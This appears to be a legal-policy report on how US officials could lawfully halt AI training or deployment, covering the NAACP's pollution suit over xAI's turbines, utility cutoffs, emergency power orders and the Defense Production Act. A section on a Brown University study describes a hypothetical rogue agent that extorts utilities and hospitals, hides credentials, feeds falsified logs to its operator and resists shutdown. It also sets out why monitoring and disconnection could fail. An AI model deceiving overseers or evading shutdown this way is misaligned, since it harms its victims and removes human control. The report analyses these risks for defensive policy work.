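Section 304 of the Clean Air Act lets private parties bring citizen suits against a company that breaks an emission limit or builds a major plant without a permit. They can ask for an injunction and for civil penalties, which go to the US Treasury. For many violations, they must first give the company, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice. If the EPA or the state files its own lawsuit and pursues it diligently, private parties generally can't bring theirs.

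The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sent their notice on February 13, 2026, and filed the complaint 60 days later, on April 14. Neither the EPA nor Mississippi had sued in the meantime. The complaint is against xAI and MZX Tech over the 27 turbines they installed between August and December 2025. The plaintiffs asked the federal court in northern Mississippi to make the companies stop running the plant until they have permits, require the best available pollution controls, and impose penalties for each day of violation.

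To bring such a suit, the NAACP has to show that the turbines harm some of its members. It describes a nurse who lives less than a mile away and wears earplugs at night because of the noise, and a couple five and a half miles away who worry about one spouse's breathing problems and have cut back on inviting family over.

On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction against the whole plant, which had grown to 33 turbines. The NAACP's expert estimated that the turbines could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The next largest industrial source in the 11-county Memphis area reported 743 tons. Only the 14 smallest turbines had proper controls for smog-forming pollution. The permanent plant that Mississippi had approved for the same address would emit about 425 tons.

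This last comparison is probably the NAACP's strongest point on fairness, because it suggests that xAI could have had both its power and a permit if it had been willing to wait. It does less to show irreparable harm. The NAACP's health expert argues that every increase in exposure raises the risk of illness, but a judge still has to decide how much risk this plant adds in a county that already has poor air. The NAACP also asked the judge to waive the security that plaintiffs normally post.

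The company kept building while the lawsuit proceeded. Gizmodo, citing *WIRED*, reported 57 turbines by mid-May, and state regulators had counted 69 by July.

| Date | Stage of the lawsuit | Turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | None | 18 |
| December 2025 | None | 27 |
| April 14, 2026 | NAACP files its complaint | 33 |
| Mid-May 2026 | Injunction request filed on May 6 | 57 |
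| July 2026 | Motions to dismiss pending | 69 |

By autumn, the alleged emissions had risen to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware).

The penalties are too small to change this behavior, so the threat to the company is the injunction. The maximum penalty is $124,426 per day for each violation. One violation lasting from August 2025 to the beginning of December 2026 would cost about $60 million, which Anthropic's rent at full delivery would cover in around 14 hours. A court could count several violations a day, but it would have to count a great many to give SpaceX a financial reason to turn anything off.

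### The Justice Department defends the turbines

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's lawsuit as a co-plaintiff so that it could dismiss the case. It did not argue that the turbines comply with the Clean Air Act. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls the department's argument for control over citizen suits novel and warns that it could give the government a powerful way to limit such suits under other laws too.

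In July, the Justice Department told the court that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also backed its June motion. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes this as fixing an apparent mistake. The Act gives the right to join a citizen suit to the administrator, but the June motion had come only from "the United States."

In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argues that Congress made federal and state officials the main enforcers of the Act and gave citizens a supporting role. The department says this is why citizens must warn the government before suing, and why a government lawsuit can displace theirs. It adds that a party that joins a case by right has the same powers as an original plaintiff, and that a plaintiff may drop a case at will before the defendant has filed an answer.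 It concludes that the government may join the case and then drop it, even if the NAACP objects.

The constitutional argument is that Article II gives the president the power to enforce federal law, including the choice to leave a violation alone. On this view, a private group that collects fines for the Treasury over the president's objection is exercising that power without answering to him. The department cites Justice Antonin Scalia's 2000 dissent, in which he wrote that such suits turn a private group into a "self-appointed mini-EPA." The majority in that case let an environmental group seek penalties but did not decide the Article II question.

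Judges on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, have shown some sympathy for this argument. In a 2024 case about an ExxonMobil plant, eight of them raised the concern that citizen suits could take over the executive branch's job. Seven others disagreed, partly because the government supported that suit, but it opposes this one.

The department also said that a shutdown would endanger national security. It attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok one of only three advanced models suitable for critical missions on both Secret and Top Secret networks. According to Stanley, Grok helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during a recent campaign, Operation Epic Fury. He warned that a shortage of electricity or spare computing capacity could prevent the military from deploying and upgrading Grok.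 Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that xAI told the Fifth Circuit in October that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations."

Stanley's declaration shows that the Pentagon uses Grok and wants more of it, but not how much of the Southaven plant's output military work needs. Serving a finished model takes far less computing than training the next one. The department also told the judge that she had no authority to weigh its reasons, because the decision to drop an enforcement case belongs to the executive alone.

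Mississippi supported the federal position. Governor Tate Reeves wrote that a forced shutdown would disrupt the state's economy. According to Route Fifty, he also said that xAI's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers.

### The October rulings

At a telephone conference in August, Chief Judge Debra Brown said that she intended to refuse dismissal. The government appealed on September 18 without waiting for a written decision, treating her delay as a refusal. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that she later held the appeal premature because she had not yet ruled. The Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case.

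On October 19, Brown let the EPA's administrator join the lawsuit but held that he could not end it. Moltzen (2026) summarizes her reasoning in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. She reasoned that Congress wanted citizens to be able to sue when regulators won't, and that regulators can block them only by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently, which the government had not done. She considered the government's national-security reasons irrelevant to whether it had the power to dismiss the lawsuit.

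Her reading fits the statute better than the government's. If officials could end any citizen suit simply by objecting, they would have little reason ever to use the method Congress provided. In its own filing, the government also cites the False Claims Act, which expressly lets it dismiss private suits brought on its behalf. Congress could have put the same power in the Clean Air Act. In 1990 it rejected an amendment that would have let the EPA take over citizens' penalty claims, though Brown gave that history little weight.

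On October 23 the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit cannot continue over the government's objection. She had rejected nearly the same argument four days earlier, so the government probably wants a formal judgment that it can appeal. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't respond to the pollution allegations.

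A week later, on October 30, Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. The company had argued that its turbines were mobile, that the Act gave the NAACP no right to sue, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional. Brown answered the constitutional argument by saying that citizens who sue in their own name, over harm to themselves, "are not exercising the federal government's executive power," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

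Her ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan may matter more for the cluster. A ruling on a motion to dismiss only decides whether a case may go forward, so it does not settle whether xAI broke the law. But it removes one of the two reasons the state gave in 2025 for why the company needed no permit. The other was that the turbines were temporary, which the NAACP argues makes no legal difference.

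If the Fifth Circuit agrees with the government on the constitutional question, the NAACP loses its suit regardless of what the turbines emit. If Brown's rulings stand, a regulator's decision not to act won't necessarily protect a company from lawsuits by its neighbors, even when the state has signed off, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out.

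### The injunction request

Brown had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24. According to Moltzen, she had still not decided the request as of October 24, more than five months after the NAACP called it an emergency. Earthjustice's case page, whose latest entry is the October 30 ruling, lists no decision on the injunction.

The October rulings improve the NAACP's chances, since the judge has now rejected the company's main reason for not having permits. But a violation doesn't automatically lead to a shutdown. In a 1982 case, the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the water-pollution permit it needed. The trial judge told it to apply for one but let the training continue, and the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to do so. SpaceX will surely cite that decision. It can also use Stanley's declaration again, because national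 security bears on the public interest.

Brown could also stop short of a full shutdown by ordering the company to turn off only the turbines without proper pollution controls, which were 19 of the 33 in May, or by giving it a deadline to install controls. Either order would reduce the pollution, which is what the NAACP is asking for, but would do little to stop the AI work.

### Do the state's permits change the case?

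The permit Mississippi issued in March covers a different set of turbines, so it doesn't legalize those already running. Under the state's rules, a later permit also doesn't excuse a company for building or operating without one. Even after the permanent plant opens, the NAACP could therefore seek penalties for the earlier months, and the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue over past violations if the company repeated them.

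The permit limits how long a shutdown could last. The NAACP wants the turbines off until xAI has the required permits and controls. Once the permanent turbines are running legally and the temporary ones are gone, a judge would have nothing left to shut down. According to court documents that Route Fifty cites, this should happen in early 2027, so an injunction granted in December might deprive SpaceX of on-site power for a few months.

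A similar dispute had already occurred in Memphis, where xAI was running turbines without permits at its older Colossus site in 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which also represents the NAACP at Southaven, threatened to sue on the NAACP's behalf. Within weeks the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The threat may well have led to cleaner turbines, but the cluster kept running.

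### Exemptions from the president

A president who wants a cluster to keep running can use Section 112 of the Clean Air Act to exempt its power plant from limits on toxic pollutants for up to two years at a time. He has to find that the technology to meet the limits isn't available and that the exemption serves national security. In 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of coal plants and some chemical plants this way, and environmental groups sued.

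An exemption of this kind would affect only part of the Southaven case. The NAACP claims that the plant breaks the rules on toxic pollutants, but its main claims concern missing construction permits, which section 112 exemptions don't cover. Trump would also have to find that suitable technology was unavailable, which would be awkward to argue because operators elsewhere run gas turbines with pollution controls, though courts might not examine that finding closely.

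Section 110(f) is more relevant to the permit claims. At the request of a plant's owner, and after a public hearing, a governor can ask the president to declare an energy emergency. If the president does, the governor can suspend parts of the state's pollution plan for that plant for up to four months. The governor must find that the emergency involves high unemployment or a loss of energy for homes, and that the suspension would help. Reeves has warned about economic disruption, but a shortage of electricity for a chatbot isn't a loss of energy for homes. The suspension also might not lift the separate federal requirement for a permit.

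The Act also lets the president exempt federal agencies' pollution sources for up to a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it. The Southaven plant belongs to MZX Tech, so the exemption could apply only if the government acquired it. The Justice Department relied on none of these provisions in its June filing. All of them favor the owner, so a developer that the White House wants to protect is harder to stop through pollution law than one that has lost its support.

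### Which computing would stop?

Even if the NAACP won completely, SpaceX would have to turn off the turbines but not the chips. It could keep the cluster running if its new grid connection supplied enough electricity, and the Energy Department has emergency powers that could help it get more. The turbines are also on trailers, so the company could move them to a site where it had a permit.

If the grid supplied only part of what the cluster needs, SpaceX would decide which machines to turn off. It might slow the training of its next Grok model, or cut the capacity it rents to Anthropic and deal with the contract dispute later. The judge would have no reason to care which, because the pollution is the same either way. A plaintiff could therefore win the case without stopping the training run they were targeting.

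SpaceX could resume an interrupted run once power returned, so cutting the power would in practice only delay it. That delay might be very useful if officials needed a few weeks to examine a model or find a legal basis for a more direct order.

Finally, a plaintiff has almost no grounds for this kind of lawsuit against a developer that buys all its electricity from the grid or gets its permits before it builds.

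## Can the government cut off the electricity?

A data center that buys all its electricity from the grid has no turbines that neighbors could sue over, but its utility can disconnect it. Officials who wanted to stop a training run could ask the utility to cut the supply. The utility would need a legal reason to agree, and the computing might continue anyway, because many data centers can run on their own generators.

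### Who controls the connection

A large data center usually takes power from high-voltage lines through a substation at or near the site, and the local utility can normally cut that supply remotely. But utilities generally have to serve any customer in their territory who pays and follows the rules. Those rules, which state regulators usually approve, let a utility disconnect customers for reasons such as unpaid bills, tampering or unsafe wiring, but not for training a dangerous model.

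Customers of a publicly owned utility also have constitutional rights against it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, because it had cut off customers in a billing dispute without telling them how to contest the bill. Tennessee law allowed a cutoff only for cause, so the Court treated continued service as a kind of property, which a public body can't take away without fair procedures. SpaceX would surely cite that decision if the utility disconnected Colossus 2 without a hearing.

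Regional grid operators balance supply and demand across many utilities. The largest, PJM Interconnection, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, including northern Virginia, which has the world's biggest concentration of data centers. In a severe shortage, PJM can order load shedding, in which utilities cut off customers regardless of what those customers are computing.

State utility commissions oversee sales to final customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale sales and interstate transmission. Authority is less clear when a data center connects directly to a power plant. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* describes a dispute over whether FERC's authority extends to how the grid operator PJM treats such sites, which may have no direct link to the public grid.

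Colossus 2 is outside PJM. Its grid power comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs its own system and isn't regulated by state commissions. The president appoints TVA's board with the Senate's consent, so the White House has more influence over this connection than over almost any other. TVA has ordered power cuts in an emergency, telling local utilities to shed load for the first time in its history during a winter storm in December 2022. But cutting off one customer because of the model it is training would be new, and SpaceX would probably sue immediately for breach of contract.

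### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

The main federal emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. The energy secretary can use it in wartime, or when he finds an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, generating plants, power lines or fuel, or "other causes." He can require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity he thinks will best meet the emergency. He can do this on his own initiative, without notice or a hearing.

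Those four words all concern supplying electricity, and the section contains no express power to withhold it from a customer. The government could argue that cutting off one customer is a way of delivering power to the others, but that argument only works during a shortage. In context, "other causes" refers to causes of an electricity emergency, so a judge would probably reject the argument that a runaway AI qualifies when the grid is working normally.

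The government would have a better case if the AI were attacking the grid. Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, covers malicious electronic attacks, actual or imminent, on the systems that control the grid. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order the measures he thinks necessary to protect the grid, for 15 days at a time. No president used this power in its first ten years. A developer would argue that an intrusion no human intended isn't "malicious," but the secretary could address the order to the utility, so the developer would have trouble keeping its power on during the dispute.

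Orders under section 202(c) can last much longer. If an order might conflict with environmental rules, it expires after at most 90 days, but the energy secretary can renew it. The Department of Energy has repeatedly renewed an order covering two generating units at Eddystone, Pennsylvania. *Order No. 202-26-24* (2026) ran from May 25 to August 22, 2026, and the next order began the following day. Environmental and consumer groups objected to both. They had to ask the department to reconsider before they could go to court, and such a request doesn't suspend the order.

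A company that breaks pollution limits because it is obeying a section 202(c) order doesn't violate environmental law, and private parties can't sue it for the breach. Congress added this protection in 2015. In 2005 the Energy Department had ordered a coal plant near Washington to keep running, and Virginia later fined the plant's owner for pollution emitted while complying. When an order may conflict with environmental law, the energy secretary must limit it to the hours the emergency requires and keep environmental harm as low as practicable.

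This part of the law could help SpaceX. If a judge shut down the Southaven turbines for lack of permits and the region then ran short of power, the secretary could order the turbines to run, and the NAACP couldn't sue over their emissions while the order was in effect. SpaceX's new grid connection makes this more plausible, because each megawatt the turbines produce reduces what the cluster takes from TVA by a megawatt.

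### Backup power in 2026

The Energy Department applied the same reasoning to data centers several times in 2026. It let PJM order large customers to run their backup generators when the grid was close to a blackout, so that there would be more electricity for homes.

The first of these orders for PJM came on January 26, during a winter storm. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) explains how it would work. PJM first has to use all available power plants, call on customers who have agreed to reduce their use, and appeal to the public. If that isn't enough, it contacts the transmission line owners, who contact local utilities, which then contact the data centers, preferably through each customer's usual account representative.

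In May, PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) asked the Department of Energy to let utilities disconnect data centers from the grid, so that they would switch automatically to their own generators. The department's July order, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), contains no such clause. It requires backup generators to run when PJM calls on them, which PJM may do only as a last resort before or during the highest of three alert levels, at which ordinary customers face blackouts. It exempts generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals and defense sites. A developer with military customers might try to claim that exemption.

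The July order extended one issued on June 30. *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* (Betz, 2026) describes the June order as letting PJM temporarily reduce power use at some data centers, though more precisely it let PJM reduce the power they took from the grid. According to the extension, conditions on the evening of July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the generators. In Florida, utilities did use backup generation during a cold spell in February (American Public Power Association, 2026).

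The October order followed the same pattern. PJM applied on October 11, and the department issued the order the next day. It covered October 13 to 16, when many power plants and transmission lines were due to be out of service for maintenance. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported that PJM could direct large customers to switch to backup power "if needed." The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) estimates that more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation is available nationwide.

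The department can act fast. On September 1 it issued another order on the day PJM applied, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-41* (2026), far faster than the court has moved in the NAACP's case. But none of these orders was meant to stop computing. If PJM had used them, data centers with backup generators would have kept their chips running on diesel, and those without generators would have had nothing to switch on.

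### State rules for cutting off large customers

The best-known state law on this subject is Texas's Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. It mainly covers customers that need at least 75 megawatts. Most of those connecting after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power during load shedding. When a shortage is near, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, can also require large customers with backup generators to run them or reduce their demand. Critics called the bill a "kill switch," but it allows cutoffs only in a grid emergency, so Texas officials couldn't use it just because a training run worried them.

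Howland (2026) reported in July, in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*, that PJM's board had proposed a similar rule, which needs FERC's approval. In a shortage, PJM would first cut off new data centers of 50 megawatts or more, unless they bring their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

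That is sensible grid policy, but it makes a later shutdown harder. A developer can avoid cuts by building its own power plant, and the utility can then no longer stop its computing. A rule meant for AI safety would instead require a data center to show, before it is connected to the grid, that it can be switched off.

Utilities can at least treat some kinds of computing differently. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining and can charge customers more if it finds that they falsely described their use. US utility commissions could probably approve separate terms for AI training too, but they would have to justify those terms under laws on rates and reliable service.

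### Pulling the plug on a rogue AI

The most detailed study of a power shutdown as a safety measure is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. It concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. It covers only models in use in the United States, not training runs.

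They describe six responses, which they call rungs of a ladder, with a power cut as the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
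| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data center | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center landlord | Officials must reach many private parties and can't miss one, with untested or unsuitable legal powers |
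| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI has computing abroad |

Officials would need to cut the power only if earlier responses had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four possible reasons for such a failure: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the AI has turned the company's own systems against it, or nobody can agree in time that the system is out of control. They point out that these problems could easily occur together, because a capable AI resisting shutdown would try to cause all of them.

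The scenario is fairly modest. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model and trains it further for commercial hacking work. It runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center, a building where multiple companies keep their computing equipment. The license gives the original developer no control over the agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account and gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring does not detect the attacks.

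The case is this size because officials might ignore legal obstacles if civilization were at stake, but would have to find a lawful way to act in a smaller crisis. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 also makes the case believable.

The report identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. Officials may not know where the agent is running. On-site backup power could also keep a data center going, as it did in two recent events that cut data centers' grid connections. Legal and institutional uncertainties are a further obstacle. Under PJM's January procedure, for example, even an order that the energy secretary had already signed had to pass through transmission owners and local utilities, and PJM expected to need more coordination with state regulators.

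Colgan and colleagues think that if companies don't shut systems down voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, with a grid cutoff as a weak backstop. They also criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. A power cut is unlikely to work if an agent can copy itself to other machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

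When a developer trains models in its own data center, finding the site is hardly a problem, because a building that can train a leading model is too big to hide. But the responses that come before a power cut are weaker. In the Brown scenario, several companies could each step in, including the data center's operator. At a site like Colossus 2, the developer, the company using the model and the operator can all be the same firm, so one refusal blocks the first four responses. Cutting the network would contain the model but wouldn't end the run. The power cut therefore matters more than in the Brown scenario, and whether it works depends mostly on the site's power supply behind the meter, meaning on its own side of the grid connection.

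### How long could a site run without the grid?

Cutting grid power would stop some training sites immediately. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the AI chips at its Atlanta site had no on-site backup generators or batteries because the grid there was reliable enough. Developers can accept the risk of an outage during training because checkpoints limit how much work is lost. At such a site, disconnection would be very effective and Colgan and colleagues' conclusion would be too pessimistic, provided someone had the legal power to order the disconnection.

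Most cloud data centers have diesel generators, often with a day or two of fuel. Backup power has worked well in Northern Virginia. In July 2024, a transmission line fault there made data centers switch to backup power, which cut demand on the grid by about 1.5 gigawatts within moments. A year later, a fire at a Loudoun County substation left data centers on backup power for several days (Gottlieb, *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*). The largest drop in PJM's history, 3.8 gigawatts, came on July 22, 2026 (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Such a large, sudden loss of demand can destabilize the grid, so PJM is considering standards that would make data centers stay connected through brief disturbances. For the same reason, utilities would want to plan any deliberate cutoff of a gigawatt site.

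Backup diesel generators would only delay a shutdown. Large generators burn roughly 7 gallons per 100 kilowatt-hours, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 7,000 gallons an hour, close to a full tanker truck. If officials could also stop fuel deliveries, the site would lose power once its tanks were empty. That might take two days, long enough for a nearly finished training run to end or for staff to copy the weights elsewhere. A grid cutoff would work much better against a run with two months left.

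A grid cutoff would not stop a site that generates all its own power. The Southaven plant could power a very large cluster without TVA. Some 59 data centers, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, are planned with their own power generation, according to research by the firm Cleanview cited in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Local opposition and doubts about reliability may keep many of them from being built as planned.

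Officials would have to cut off the gas at such a site, and the law on gas has the same gap as the law on electricity. The president can allocate gas in a declared supply emergency to protect homes and hospitals, and federal safety regulators can close a hazardous pipeline. Neither power applies when the danger comes from an AI model rather than from a gas shortage or the pipeline itself.

Utilities and gas suppliers are more useful to a government that already has a court order against the developer. If SpaceX defied an injunction requiring it to end a training run, a judge could use the All Writs Act to order TVA and the gas supplier to help enforce it. At Colossus 2 the judge would need both, because cutting off only one supply could leave enough power to continue the run.

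## Does the Defense Production Act let the president stop AI work?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 might let the president give orders about the computing itself, whereas judges, pollution regulators and utilities need some other reason to act, such as a hacked computer, a missing permit or a power shortage. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so the government could put military needs ahead of civilian ones, and it covers buildings and services as well as copper and steel.

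The Act probably doesn't let the president ban a training run just because the model is dangerous. He could try to displace the run by ordering the company to put government work first or to reserve the cluster for other uses, and the company would risk prosecution if it ignored the order while fighting it in court. These powers expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them again.

### What is left of the Act

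Three of the original law's seven titles remain in force. Congress has let the other four lapse, including the one that gave the president power to requisition property. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize government contracts, and Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including the power to demand information from companies.

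Title III can't stop AI work, because a company can turn down the money it offers. Presidents use it often, most recently to raise fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported in October 2026. The government comes closest to control under Title III when it buys shares. In July 2025 MP Materials, a rare-earths mining company, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, enough to become its largest shareholder, but the same sum would buy very little of SpaceX.

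A halt would have to come from Title I, which gives the president two powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, he can require that defense orders "take priority over performance under any other contract or order" and make any capable company accept them. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Officials use the priority power routinely. They have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, as James Baker, a former military appeals judge who now teaches law at Syracuse University, has documented.

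### Filling the cluster with government work

A rated order is a government contract or order that a company must fill before its ordinary business. The federal purchasing rules on *Priorities and Allocations* describe two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders go first. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for unremarkable things. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that rated orders already cover software and IT services.

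If the Pentagon sent SpaceX a DX order for most of Colossus 2 for three months, to run military simulations and serve Grok to the armed forces, SpaceX would have to schedule that work ahead of its next training run. The government wouldn't need to prove anything about the model, and a judge would be reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon about how much computing it needs.

SpaceX would also have trouble refusing. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may normally reject a rated order for a service it doesn't perform, or for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A developer that owns its cluster and has never rented it out could try to refuse on those grounds, though the department can overrule it. SpaceX has a weaker case because it has rented capacity to Anthropic.

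A rated order has serious problems as a way to stop a particular run, including cost. Three months of the capacity Anthropic rents, which is only part of the cluster, would cost more than $9 billion at its full-delivery price. The stopgap spending law now in force, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), also bars the Pentagon from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon could perhaps enlarge an existing AI contract, but probably not by billions of dollars without going back to Congress.

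SpaceX could also fill the order from the capacity it rents to Anthropic and keep training Grok on its own. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages if it breaks other contracts to obey an order. McDonnell Douglas used this defense when Eastern Air Lines sued it for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War, because military production had come first. In 1976 the Fifth Circuit let the manufacturer rely on the Act even where officials had pressed for priority informally. Anthropic might therefore lose its computing capacity and have no claim against SpaceX.

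A company that receives a rated order has to rearrange its schedule only as much as it needs to deliver on time, so a run could continue on any leftover chips. SpaceX would have 10 working days to accept or reject a DX order and 15 for a DO order, although the deadlines are much shorter for some emergency orders. A run in its last two weeks might finish before the government's work arrived.

### Can "allocate" mean "cease"?

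An allocation order could restrict the training run itself. It might allow SpaceX to use Colossus 2 for 90 days to serve existing models and do defense work, but not to train a new model. SpaceX couldn't satisfy that order by evicting Anthropic.

The wording of Title I gives the government a decent argument. Congress defined "facilities" to include nearly all buildings except farms, churches and private homes, along with services relating to their use, so a data center fits easily. The president may allocate a facility "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate, and a ban on one use is a condition in the ordinary sense of the word.

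History also suggests that the Defense Production Act lets the president stop work. In 1942 Congress gave President Roosevelt the power to allocate materials and facilities in nearly the same words. The War Production Board, which ran the wartime economy, ended civilian car production that February. In October it ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping the miners would dig copper instead. Congress reused the language in the 1950 Act, presumably knowing how officials had used it.

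The Commerce Department, which would handle computing under the current delegation of powers, also reads "allocate" to include stopping production. Its rules describe a type of allocation order called a directive. Officials can use one to make a company stop or reduce production of an item, forbid it to use particular materials, services or facilities, or divert them to another purpose.

But in all these examples officials stopped one activity to supply another. The car plants switched to making tanks and aircraft, and the gold order was meant to free labor and equipment for metals the military needed. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. An order that left Colossus 2 idle would not direct its chips to any other use, so it would not be an allocation.

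The 1942 statute applied only when the president was satisfied that defense needs would cause a shortage. Title I's allocation clause has no such condition, which helps the government, but Commerce Department rules largely restore it. They say officials should allocate only if rated orders can't secure enough supply, or if relying on those orders would badly disrupt the economy. The department could amend the rules, and in an emergency it could skip the usual comment period. Until it amended them, a judge would probably hold the department to the existing rules.

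A shortage of computing would not be hard to show in 2026. The government could file a declaration like the Pentagon's in the NAACP case, which warned of too little computing for Grok. It could reserve Colossus 2 for serving models and defending networks, and forbid training because it uses too many chips. That order has a real chance in court if the military then uses the capacity. If the machines sit idle, SpaceX's lawyers will dispute that there was a shortage.

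Congress also generally ended allocation in civilian markets in 1953, with exceptions, according to the notes to the statute published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service. To use an exception, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that he can't otherwise meet defense needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for controls on the "general distribution" of a material. An order about one company's cluster would probably not need them, while an order rationing AI chips across the whole industry would.

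### What counts as national defense?

Congress defines national defense as a list of programs, including military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity," as well as the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The list has grown over the years. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition to subsidize industries they favor. The law professor Dan Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that a truly socialist president would do well to read the Act carefully.

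Stopping an AI system that was attacking utilities and hospitals would fall within the Act's definition of national defense, since it would protect critical infrastructure. Stopping a model that might one day help someone make a pathogen is a less certain case, though officials would call it homeland security, and judges seldom question that sort of label. The broad definition gives the president more reasons to use Title I, but he can still use it only to prioritize contracts or allocate resources.

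Courts' reluctance to find large new powers in old laws is probably a bigger obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims vast economic or political authority needs clear permission from Congress. In 2021 the Supreme Court refused to let health officials halt evictions nationwide under a 1944 law about the spread of disease, which mentioned measures like fumigation and disinfection. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that the Court recently used the doctrine against the president's emergency tariffs. A claim that the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president decide which AI models may exist would invite the same objection.

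The government has some answers to a challenge under the major questions doctrine. Congress plainly intended Title I to let presidents direct private companies, which can't be said of the public health law used to ban evictions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security. A narrow order would also be much more likely to survive in court than a general one. Telling one company to use one building for defense work for 90 days looks like something the Act's drafters would recognize. Forbidding everyone to train models above a certain size looks more like a licensing system, which Congress hasn't passed.

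### Who would be in court first?

Training a dangerous model breaks no particular law, which makes it hard to stop through an ordinary lawsuit. A Title I order would solve that problem, because disobeying a valid order from the president or his delegate violates the Act. Section 706 lets the government ask a court for an injunction against violations and says the court "shall" grant one without requiring a bond. An injunction would not be automatic, since in 1944 the Supreme Court read similar words in a wartime price-control law as leaving the judge some discretion. Still, the government would be arguing about whether a company broke an order, not about how likely a disaster is.

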